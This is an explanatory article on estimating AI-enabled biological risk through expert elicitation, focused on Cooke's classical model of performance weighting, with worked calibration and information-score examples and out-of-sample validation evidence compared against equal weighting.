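# Performance-weighted expert elicitation for estimating AI-enabled biological risk

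## Why biological risk from AI is estimated by asking experts

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about quantities that nobody can measure directly, and how uncertain the experts are about them. Nuclear regulators have long used it to estimate the risks of power plants, and researchers now use it to estimate whether artificial intelligence makes biological attacks more likely. To combine a panel's answers into one figure, the analyst can weight every expert equally or use performance weighting, which means first asking the experts questions with known answers and then giving more weight to those who answer well.

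Estimates of biological risk from AI concern the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic and how much AI changes it. Making them requires definitions of "large" and "human-caused". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, biologists, biosecurity specialists and generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, set the threshold at 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and counted only attacks by one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The second definition excludes epidemics started by larger groups, which the first could include, so two experts who agree about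 the underlying risks might still give quite different figures if they use different definitions.

### Baseline risk, conditional risk and uplift

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Baseline risk is the yearly probability without any particular assumption about AI. Conditional risk is that probability under a stated assumption, such as that AI systems have reached a certain score on a virology test, or that they have reached it and governments have also introduced certain safeguards. Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises people's success at a task compared with the tools they already had, usually the internet.

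The baseline is less simple than it sounds. A forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached already contains whatever the expert expects AI to be like in 2028. If C stands for the AI capability and E for the epidemic, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

Suppose an expert gives the capability a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent if it does and 0.2 per cent if it does not. The unconditional forecast is then 0.36 per cent. The capability seems to raise the risk a little less than threefold when compared with that forecast, but the rise is fivefold when compared with the risk without the capability. Righetti comes closer to the second comparison. He breaks the path to an epidemic into a chain of factors, estimates each one, and then changes only the factors he thinks AI would affect.

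The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. In research on AI risk it usually means the difference a model makes to the probability that somebody succeeds at one step. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses it more broadly, for how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Even in the narrow sense, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent can be read as five percentage points or as a doubling. Doubling the probability of success at one step would double the risk of an epidemic if every other factor stayed the same, but an easier task may also tempt more people to try it. Righetti allows for this by raising the share of people in some groups who would make an attempt.

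### Why the record of attacks is not enough

Insurers estimate the yearly risk of house fires by counting past fires, but bioterrorist attacks of any kind have been very rare, and no terrorist has yet set off an epidemic.

A record with no deliberate epidemics gives some information about the risk, but not much. Suppose fifty years have passed without one. The chance of that would be about 95 per cent if the true risk were 0.1 per cent a year, and still about 60 per cent if it were 1 per cent a year. The yearly risk would have to be nearly 6 per cent for the chance to fall to 5 per cent. Experts' published baseline estimates are well below that, in the range where the record gives little basis for choosing between them.

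The number of past human-caused epidemics is also open to dispute. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza outbreak as a possible accidental release, and with so few events, counting one epidemic instead of zero greatly changes the estimated frequency. An analyst can borrow frequencies from related events in other fields, as Righetti does for some of his factors, but somebody has to judge which events are related. Any frequency from before the present generation of AI systems also leaves out the effect of those systems, which is what people want to know.

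Attempts to cause an epidemic should be more common than epidemics, but they are hard to count because the people who make them hide their intentions. In an interview for The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company's cases were nothing like a comic-book villain announcing a plan. Anthropic had cut off several scientists whose work with its models could have helped to develop biological weapons. It could not determine whether the work was legitimate, and the same research can lead to a vaccine, so nobody can say whether these cases should be counted as attempts. Governments may know more, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from AI, the relevant data are often classified, especially when states are the ones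 using the AI.

Because such epidemics are rare, experts also have to be weighted by something other than their record of forecasting them. If one expert puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent, ten years without one are only about 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the United States government, for the general point that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal.

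### What a test score leaves out

AI systems, unlike attackers, are easy to test. Developers and outside researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme, and they score highly in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which are thought to matter most for real-world risk.

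A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a test, which is only part of what determines whether it could help someone cause an epidemic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that benchmarks leave out the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands, and don't show whether a beginner can get expert-level help from a model or use that help over weeks of work. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a model that does badly on the benchmarks probably adds little risk, while one that does well might add a lot or almost none. Today's models do well, so their scores leave the size of the risk uncertain.

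Uplift trials come closer to measuring the risk by giving one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a task. These trials are slow and expensive, and a realistic one could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Ho and Berg think the results could overstate or understate the risk. They may overstate it if the substitute task is too easy or if participants are given a laboratory that a real attacker would struggle to get. They may understate it if the trial ends too soon or if volunteers care less about succeeding than an attacker would. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying that it is unsure how measured uplift carries over to the real world, and that its best estimates rest on a probabilistic model.

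Even a flawless laboratory trial would provide only part of what a risk estimate needs. Righetti asks what would follow if a study found that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to complete a demanding piece of laboratory work. Converting that result into a yearly risk would also require the number of people with the means and the wish to do harm, the share of them who would act in a given year, the share whom the police or other defences would stop, and the chance that an outbreak would spread. No laboratory trial measures any of these. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that capabilities are indicators of risk, not measures of it.

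Ideally, a formula would convert capability scores directly into risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats such a mapping as desirable but uses experts as an intermediate step, citing the nuclear industry as precedent. Murray and colleagues think reliance on experts should shrink as tests become more realistic. That seems right for the laboratory steps, but it is harder to see which test would replace judgement about how many people will want to cause an epidemic.

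### What the experts are asked

A target question is one whose answer the analyst wants but does not have. A seed question, also called a calibration question, comes from the same field, but the analyst knows the answer, or soon will, and the experts do not. Words like "likely" mean different things to different people, so the experts answer in numbers, usually quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Experts commonly give three, at 5, 50 and 95 per cent. The middle one is the median, and the outer two bound a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Experts can also answer this way about a risk, by giving low, middle and high values for its yearly probability, as the reviewers of Righetti's estimates did.

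Food prices offer a harmless way to illustrate the method. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions that a facilitator wrote from past changes in food prices, and target questions about prices after Britain left the European Union. A similar exercise could have a panel of three and twenty seed questions, each about how much the price of one food changed in a certain year. All the numbers that follow are invented.

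For butter, Anna gives −2, 4 and 12 per cent. The true figure is 9, which lies between her median and her upper quantile. By itself this shows almost nothing, because she should expect the true figure to fall in that interval 45 per cent of the time. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives a real example, in which one expert estimated the share of American pig iron that Indiana consumed and the recorded answer, 34.9 per cent, fell in the same interval. Only a series of answers is informative. Three quantiles divide the number line into four intervals, and over twenty questions an expert whose probabilities are right should see about one true value below the lower quantile, nine between the lower quantile and the median, nine between the median and the upper quantile, and one above the upper quantile. Anna's results match this exactly, so she is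 well calibrated, which means that things she calls 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time.

Ben is more confident than Anna. He gives 3, 4 and 5 per cent for butter and equally narrow ranges for everything else, and eleven of the twenty true values fall outside his ranges. If each range had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the chance of missing eleven or more would be below one in a million. Ben may know a great deal about food, perhaps more than Anna, but he underestimates how far wrong he can be.

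Carla knows little about any particular food, but she knows how much food prices generally move in a year, so she gives −10, 4 and 30 per cent for each of the twenty foods. Her results also come out at one, nine, nine and one, so she is as well calibrated as Anna. But her range is 40 points wide and Anna's is 14, so Anna is more informative, and a shopkeeper planning next year's prices would learn much less from Carla. A good expert needs to be both calibrated and informative. An expert who is informative but poorly calibrated, like Ben, misleads anyone who takes the ranges at face value.

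More seed questions give a more reliable measure of each expert's performance, but they also take more of the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) leaves this trade-off to the analyst.

### Two ways of combining a panel

Suppose the target question is whether butter will rise by more than 20 per cent next year. Anna puts the chance at 1 per cent, Ben at zero and Carla at 15 per cent. Equal weighting gives their plain average, a little over 5 per cent. Performance weighting, based on the seed questions, might give Anna nine tenths of the weight, Carla one tenth and Ben none, which lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent. Both methods are linear pools, or weighted arithmetic averages of the experts' probabilities, and differ only in how the weights are set. When the outcome is rare, the choice of method can easily halve or double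 the result, because one high answer raises the plain average so much.

Several AI risk exercises use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate again. Murray and colleagues explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce consensus. The analyst must therefore still choose how to combine the experts' final estimates.

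The main argument for equal weights is that averaging cancels some of the experts' errors. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of n experts has an error variance of only σ²/n. Removing experts or reducing their weights loses some of this benefit. Equal weights also need no seed questions, so nobody can accuse the analyst of choosing questions that favour a particular expert. But errors cancel less when they are correlated. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ² however large the panel is. Biosecurity specialists who have read the same papers and attended the same workshops may well share a good part of their error, and performance weighting can't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes.

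Performance weighting can reduce the influence of an expert like Ben, whose ranges missed the true value on eleven of twenty seed questions. People differ in how well they know the limits of their own knowledge, and a professorship or a long list of publications doesn't guarantee that skill. Seed questions test it by asking experts for values the analyst can check. After seeing Ben's results, an analyst would need a reason to keep giving him a third of the total weight.

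The reason, if there is one, would be that the seed questions were a poor guide. Performance weights help only if the people who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets, and critics have long objected that the weights change with the choice of seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), a paper on the best-known method of performance weighting, shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can also score very badly when a single surprise affects all the seeds. If the twenty food prices had come from a year when energy costs jumped, most of them would have been above Anna's ranges, and she would have looked no better than Ben.

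## How the classical model turns answers into weights

The best-known method of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. It gives each expert two scores on the seed questions, one for statistical accuracy and one for information, and bases the expert's weight on their product. It then combines the experts' judgments in an ordinary linear pool, an idea that McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. Stone's formula works with any weights, and Cooke added a rule for computing them from the experts' answers.

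### Statistical accuracy

If an expert's probabilities are right, the true value falls in the four intervals, or bins, around the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N seed questions the analyst counts the true values in each bin and divides by N, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). Cooke measures the gap between the two by the relative information,

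I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where the sum runs over the four bins, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing. I(s, p) is zero when the shares equal the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some gap by chance. If the true values fall in the bins independently and with probabilities p, then 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins, because the shares must add up to one). Statistical accuracy is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). This is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

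Take two invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions. For expert A, the counts in the four bins are 1, 4, 5 and 0, so

I(s, p) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.075.

Multiplying A's relative information by 2N, which is 20, gives 1.50. A chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.50 about 68 per cent of the time, so A's statistical accuracy is 0.68. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, which should miss only one in ten, so B is overconfident. B's relative information is 0.751, the test value is 15.0, and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

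Small differences in this score mean little. With ten seeds nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) describe two experts who give identical outer quantiles on ten seeds, yet one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. Their answers differ only in four medians, where the second expert gives the true value. The second expert scores lower because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the score is only a rough indication, especially since the chi-squared approximation is poor with so few seeds. The model's weights are still proportional to the score, so if the two experts were equally informative, the second would get about half the weight of the first.

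Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten seeds can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that expert panels usually contain such differences. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* reanalyses 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75.1 per cent of whom score below 0.05, the conventional threshold for doubting a statistical hypothesis. Some of those scores may be too low because the test assumes that the seeds are independent.

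### Information

Anna and Carla get a perfect accuracy score of 1 because their results both split 1, 9, 9 and 1, but their information scores differ.

Three quantiles do not make a complete distribution, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed, the true value, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. This is the background range. The analyst then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin: 5 per cent between the bottom of the range and the lower quantile, 45 per cent between the lower quantile and the median, and so on. The information score compares the result with a distribution that is flat across the whole range. If rₖ is the fraction of the range that bin k covers, the score for one question is

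Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. It is zero for an expert whose distribution is flat, and it rises as the quantiles move closer together.

For butter, Anna gave −2, 4 and 12 per cent, Ben 3, 4 and 5, and Carla −10, 4 and 30. The answers run from −10 to 30, so the background range is −14 to 34. Anna's four bins cover 12, 6, 8 and 22 of the range's 48 points, which gives her a score of 0.83. Ben scores 2.54 and Carla 0.06.

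These scores depend on who else is on the panel. Without Carla, the background range would shrink to between −3.4 and 13.4, and Anna's score for the same answer would fall from 0.83 to 0.03. For this reason, Cooke warns against comparing information scores across studies.

The flat background suits food prices but not quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, such as a yearly risk that one expert puts at one in a million and another at one in ten. For these quantities, the usual choice is a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane put the threshold for switching at about four orders of magnitude, and say they base this on experience, not theory.

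The way the analyst fills in the distribution also affects the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Suppose an expert gives 5, 15 and 25 for a percentage, and the background range is 0 to 100. The model then gives a 2.7 per cent chance that the true value is above 60. The expert said only that there is a 5 per cent chance it is above 25, and the analyst's assumption determines how much of that probability lies above 60. Anyone who wants the probability of a catastrophe should therefore ask the experts for it directly rather than read it off the tail of a distribution built this way.

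### From scores to weights

An expert's raw weight is statistical accuracy times information, or zero if the accuracy is below a cutoff, α. Dividing each raw weight by their total makes the weights add up to one. The combined distribution is the linear pool

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x),

where wₑ is the weight of expert e and fₑ is that expert's distribution. For experts A and B, with information scores of 1 and 2 and no cutoff, the whole calculation looks like this:

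| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| I(s, p) | 0.075 | 0.751 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.0036 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

B is twice as informative as A but gets almost no weight. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of nearly 380. The highest information score among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected from older studies was 3.81.

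Cooke intended accuracy to dominate, so that experts couldn't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. This works because the information score is logarithmic. Halving the distances between an expert's quantiles adds at most about 0.6 to it (0.9 × ln 2), whereas a few more misses can divide the accuracy score by a hundred. The information score therefore matters mostly when experts are similarly accurate. Anna and Carla have the same accuracy score, so if butter is typical of the twenty foods, their weights are in the ratio 0.83 to 0.06, or about 93 per cent to 7 per cent. Ben has by far the highest information score, but because he missed eleven of the twenty, his accuracy score is no higher than 0.000014 and his weight is practically zero.

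The model discriminates more sharply between experts when there are more seeds. If A and B had the same shares over twenty seeds instead of ten, A's accuracy would fall to 0.39 and B's to about 0.0000014, and the ratio between them would grow from nearly 380 to nearly 290,000. Accuracy scores from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore on different scales. To compare them, an analyst can use the smaller N in the formula for both studies and leave the observed shares unchanged.

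Cooke describes three ways to set the cutoff. The analyst can keep every expert, fix a threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or optimise. To optimise, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cutoff, pools the experts who reach it, and reads off the pool's quantiles for the seed questions. The analyst then scores the pool for accuracy and information as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of the two scores.

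Optimising usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In the simulated eight-expert panels of *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the optimised weights were as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.4 experts had shared the weight equally, compared with about 3 to 4.5 experts without a cutoff. An optimised pool therefore loses most of the benefit of averaging out independent errors, and depends heavily on the right expert having scored well on the seeds.

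Experts with zero weight still influence the result, because their answers help to set the background range. Hanea and Nane cite a study of ice sheets and sea level in which removing one such expert lowered the pool's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe a defence study in which optimising failed. Three experts tied on 0.93, the highest score possible with thirteen seeds, and the pool of all three performed worse than the best of them alone. Leaving out one particular expert of the three fixed this. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts' answers caused the problem, but they do not have a full explanation.

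Cooke rejects the more direct approach of choosing whichever weights give the pool the best score, because those weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did. This approach would also give experts a reason to misreport their beliefs to influence the result.

### Honesty in the long run

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Cooke's weights are asymptotically strictly proper, meaning they have this property only in the limit as the number of seeds grows. Even then, they need a cutoff, and the proofs assume that the expert regards the seeds as independent.

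A single seed question shows why the limit matters. With N = 1, the accuracy score is 0.66 if the true value falls in one of the inner bins and 0.11 if it falls in an outer one. An honest expert has a 90 per cent chance of an inner bin, for an expected score of about 0.61. The expert can raise this to 0.66 by stretching the range until it is certain to contain the answer, although the wider range lowers the information score. This tactic is less effective with more seeds, because a calibrated expert's ranges should sometimes miss the true value. An expert with no misses can score up to 0.55 on ten seeds but only 0.24 on twenty. The median study in the reanalysis of 45 had ten seeds, so the theorem gives limited protection in practice. This weakness would matter most on a panel whose members knew the formula and cared about their weights.

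### Averaging distributions and averaging quantiles

A tempting shortcut is to average the experts' lower quantiles, medians and upper quantiles separately instead of pooling their distributions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, calls the linear pool vertical averaging and the shortcut horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each averages the experts' curves on a graph of cumulative probability.

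Averaging experts' quantiles can give very different results from averaging their distributions. Suppose one expert gives 5, 15 and 25 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a percentage, and another gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the quantiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. Averaging the distributions with equal weights, over a background range of 0 to 100, gives quantiles of about 6, 35 and 59. The first method implies a 90 per cent chance that the truth lies between 22.5 and 42.5, even though the experts give that interval probabilities of about 12 and 13 per cent. The second method produces a distribution with two peaks, one for each expert.

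If two experts give normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, averaging their quantiles gives another normal distribution with variance σ², however large d is. The equally weighted pool, which averages their probability densities, has variance σ² + d²/4. The d²/4 term comes from the experts' disagreement, which averaging the quantiles removes.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove it. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance, which it presents as a possible advantage. A good argument for this view is that the linear pool is too wide if every expert is well calibrated. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) adds that averaged quantiles can be too narrow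 when the experts' own distributions are too narrow, and proposes a compromise between the two methods.

The evidence from expert panels favours pooling experts' distributions over averaging their quantiles. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on the seed questions of 49 studies. At the 5 per cent level, a statistical test would reject the accuracy of averaged quantiles in 28 studies, performance-weighted pools in 3, and equally weighted pools in 2. Overconfidence probably explains the gap. When each expert's range is too narrow, pooling makes up some of the missing width by preserving the disagreement between experts, which averaging quantiles discards. Averaging quantiles could easily do better on a panel of well-calibrated forecasters.

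### Events that happen or do not

The classical model is built for continuous quantities, such as a price or a rate, so a yes-or-no question, such as whether a human-caused epidemic begins in 2028, doesn't fit its format. Asking for the number of such epidemics doesn't help, because an expert who puts the risk at 1 per cent would have to answer zero for all three quantiles, leaving no bins between them in which to count outcomes.

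Cooke's original work included a version for discrete events, in which experts give probabilities instead of quantiles. According to Hanea and Nane, it has had few applications and needs many more seed questions than the quantile version to score experts reliably. For rare events, it would need a very large number of questions. If an expert correctly gives a 1 per cent probability to each of a hundred independent events, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them will happen.

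A linear pool can combine low, middle and high estimates of the yearly probability, such as those Righetti's reviewers gave. But nobody can observe the true probability of an epidemic in 2028, so no seed question of the same kind can have a known answer. The weights would have to come from seed questions about measurable quantities, and the analyst would have to assume that experts who answer those well are also good at judging the probability of a rare event.

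Hanea and Nane give a reason to doubt that assumption. They see no grounds for expecting good performance on one type of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other. Neither task is the same as judging a rare event, so the studies don't refute the assumption. Still, weights from the classical model can be calculated correctly and be a poor guide to who is right on the target question.

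Probabilities of single events also raise the question of whether a linear pool is the right way to combine them. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which takes a weighted geometric average of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one. If one expert puts a risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the equally weighted linear pool gives 5.05 per cent and the logarithmic pool about 1.04. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity to very low probabilities as a merit, because an expert may have good grounds for calling something very unlikely. However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* points out that a single answer of zero forces the pool to zero, whatever the other experts answer. This is a serious drawback if the panel includes an overconfident expert.

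### Other ways to use a track record

The Brier score is the most familiar score for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. It needs no bins and is strictly proper for each question. An analyst can average it over a forecaster's whole record and give more weight to forecasters with lower averages.

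The Brier score is less useful when probabilities are tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent. If it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. If it does, they are 0.998 and 0.980. The scores barely differ in either case, despite the tenfold disagreement about the risk. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It separates the two forecasters much more clearly if the event occurs, at −6.9 against −4.6, but hardly at all if it does not.

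Cooke objects more generally to scoring questions one at a time. Suppose an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of a hundred coin tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 for every toss whether the coin lands heads fifty times or a hundred, so the total is the same in both cases, even though the expert's probabilities were badly wrong for the series in the second. The classical model avoids this by comparing the whole set of results with the stated probabilities, but it no longer guarantees that honesty is the expert's best strategy on each question.

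The quantile score, also called the pinball score, is the counterpart of the Brier score for quantiles. If x is the true value and q is the expert's quantile at level τ, the penalty is τ(x − q) when x is above q and (1 − τ)(q − x) when it is below. The penalty for a true value above the 95 per cent quantile is thus nineteen times the penalty for one the same distance below it. The true rise in the price of butter was 9 per cent, and summing the penalties over the three quantiles gives 3.2 for Anna, 4.5 for Carla and 6.6 for Ben.

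The quantile score depends on how far the true value was from each quantile, whereas the classical model uses only the bin that the value fell in. But the penalties are in the units of the question, so an analyst has to rescale them before adding up scores for prices, percentages and numbers of people. Narrow ranges can also compensate for misses. Cooke illustrates this with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the same idea to a whole distribution. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads all the probability evenly between 0 and 0.7, which rules out 30 per cent of the true values. Another spreads it evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, which rules out 60 per cent. Both have the same expected score. This may be acceptable when the aim is to be close on average, but it is less so in risk analysis, where the values that an expert wrongly rules out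 may be the ones that cause the harm.

A scheme can borrow the classical model's seed questions without its formulas. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) combined several AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using a fifth of the questions as seeds. They call their weights "Cooke-style", but their method has no test of bin counts, information score or cutoff. Each model's weight is proportional to the exponential of its average logarithmic score, which in their default setting equals the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model with a geometric mean of 80 per cent would therefore get only twice the weight of one with 40 per cent. This difference is far smaller than in the classical model, which gave expert A almost two hundred times the weight of expert B.

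Some schemes that look similar don't use a track record. Cooke mentions one from climate modelling that weights each source by the inverse of its stated variance. If we take variance as proportional to the square of the range, this scheme would give Ben about 98 per cent of the weight in the butter forecasts. Such weights work only if the sources that claim to be the most precise really are, and Cooke finds that this is not generally true of experts.

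Forecasting tournaments use track records to select people instead of weighting them. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's guide to forecasting methods, research has found that they consistently outpredict other experts. Selection is a coarse form of performance weighting, in which everyone below the cutoff gets zero weight. It can draw on a much longer record than the ten or so seed questions of a typical panel, which makes it easier to distinguish skill from luck. But that record comes from questions on other subjects, whereas the classical model tests people on the field in which it will use their answers. A superforecaster may be excellent at predicting elections and know very little about what makes a laboratory procedure fail.

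## Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting across fields

Most of the evidence on performance weighting comes from a public database of expert panels that used the classical model. Cooke and Louis Goossens published results from the first 45 studies in 2008, and researchers have since added dozens more, on subjects from food poisoning to air traffic control. Researchers seldom learn the answers to the target questions, so they compare performance weights with equal weights on the seed questions.

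### Testing weights on held-back seeds

The simplest comparison scores both pools on all the seeds. Cooke and Goossens found that performance weighting did better on this test, and Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same in 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. The score is statistical accuracy times information, and by geometric mean the performance-weighted pool scored 3.36 times as high as the equally weighted one. But this is in-sample validation, which uses the same seeds to set the weights and test them. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the performance-weighted pool its best score on those seeds, so equal weights would be unlikely to win often.

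Out-of-sample validation tests a weighting on questions that were not used to compute it. Colson and Cooke use 80 per cent of the seeds to compute the weights and the other 20 per cent to score the two pools. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the eight used for the weights, so they repeat this for each one and average the results.

The 80/20 split is a compromise. Weights based on fewer seeds are erratic and differ greatly from those the full study would use, but each seed added to the weighting leaves one fewer for testing. With only two test seeds, there are just five possible accuracy scores, from 0.94 when the true values fall in different inner bins to 0.007 when both fall in the same outer bin.

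### The pooled record

Robert Clemen first raised the question of out-of-sample performance in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke objected that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

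Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin that lands heads half the time. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent. They predict the tosses equally well, so performance weighting gives them equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled chance of the missing tail falls to 32 per cent. The bias is largest when the experts are tied, as they are here, but it also occurs when two seed questions out of ten are held back, so results from 80/20 splits may slightly understate the case for performance weights.

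Cooke's early test took panels with at least 16 seeds and used each half of the seeds to predict the other half. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) then tried every possible split, or 1,022 for a study with ten seeds. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80/20 test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seeds.

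| Analysis | Studies | Out-of-sample test | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008) | 14 | Leave out one seed at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke (2008) | 13 | Each half of the seeds predicts the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke (2017) | 33 | 80/20 split | 26 of 33 studies |
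| Cooke and colleagues (2020) | 49 | 80/20 split | 42 of 49 studies |

Clemen's result could easily be luck, since nine or more wins in 14 would happen about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. The chance of 42 or more wins in 49 would be about one in five million. That calculation treats the studies as independent, but some are closely related. Six of the 49 are panels on grants for enrolling children in health insurance, and four are on antimicrobial resistance in different European countries. Even if each of these groups counted as a single loss, performance weighting would still have won at least 32 of 41.

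Results from other research groups are less consistent. Lin and Cheng repeated the leave-one-out test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but found none when they expanded the test to 40 studies. In *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2016) reports that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from the published ones, and that he could not identify six of the 28 studies. He also found errors in the code of Flandoli and colleagues (2011). Rerunning one of their studies with checked code changed a narrow win for performance weighting into a clear loss, so the corrections did not always favour Cooke's own method. Both 80/20 analyses use Eggstaff's code, the only validation code that had been checked against Cooke's software.

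Individual studies are very noisy. In the 33-study analysis, the ratio of the performance-weighted pool's out-of-sample score to the equal-weighted pool's ranges from 0.44 to about 7.5. Equal weighting won in-sample on only one panel, about health insurance in Nebraska, but performance weighting clearly won there out of sample, with a ratio of 1.73. On a panel about surgical procedures, performance weighting won in-sample by 0.61 to 0.36 but scored less than half as much as equal weighting on the held-back seeds.

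### Narrower ranges and lower accuracy

Across the 49 studies, the geometric mean of the out-of-sample ratios is 1.63, so the performance-weighted pool typically scores 63 per cent higher than the equally weighted pool. All of this advantage comes from information, because mean statistical accuracy is lower with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54. Colson and Cooke found that performance-weighted pools had information scores about twice as high as those of equally weighted pools, which by Cooke's rule of thumb means 90 per cent ranges about half as wide.

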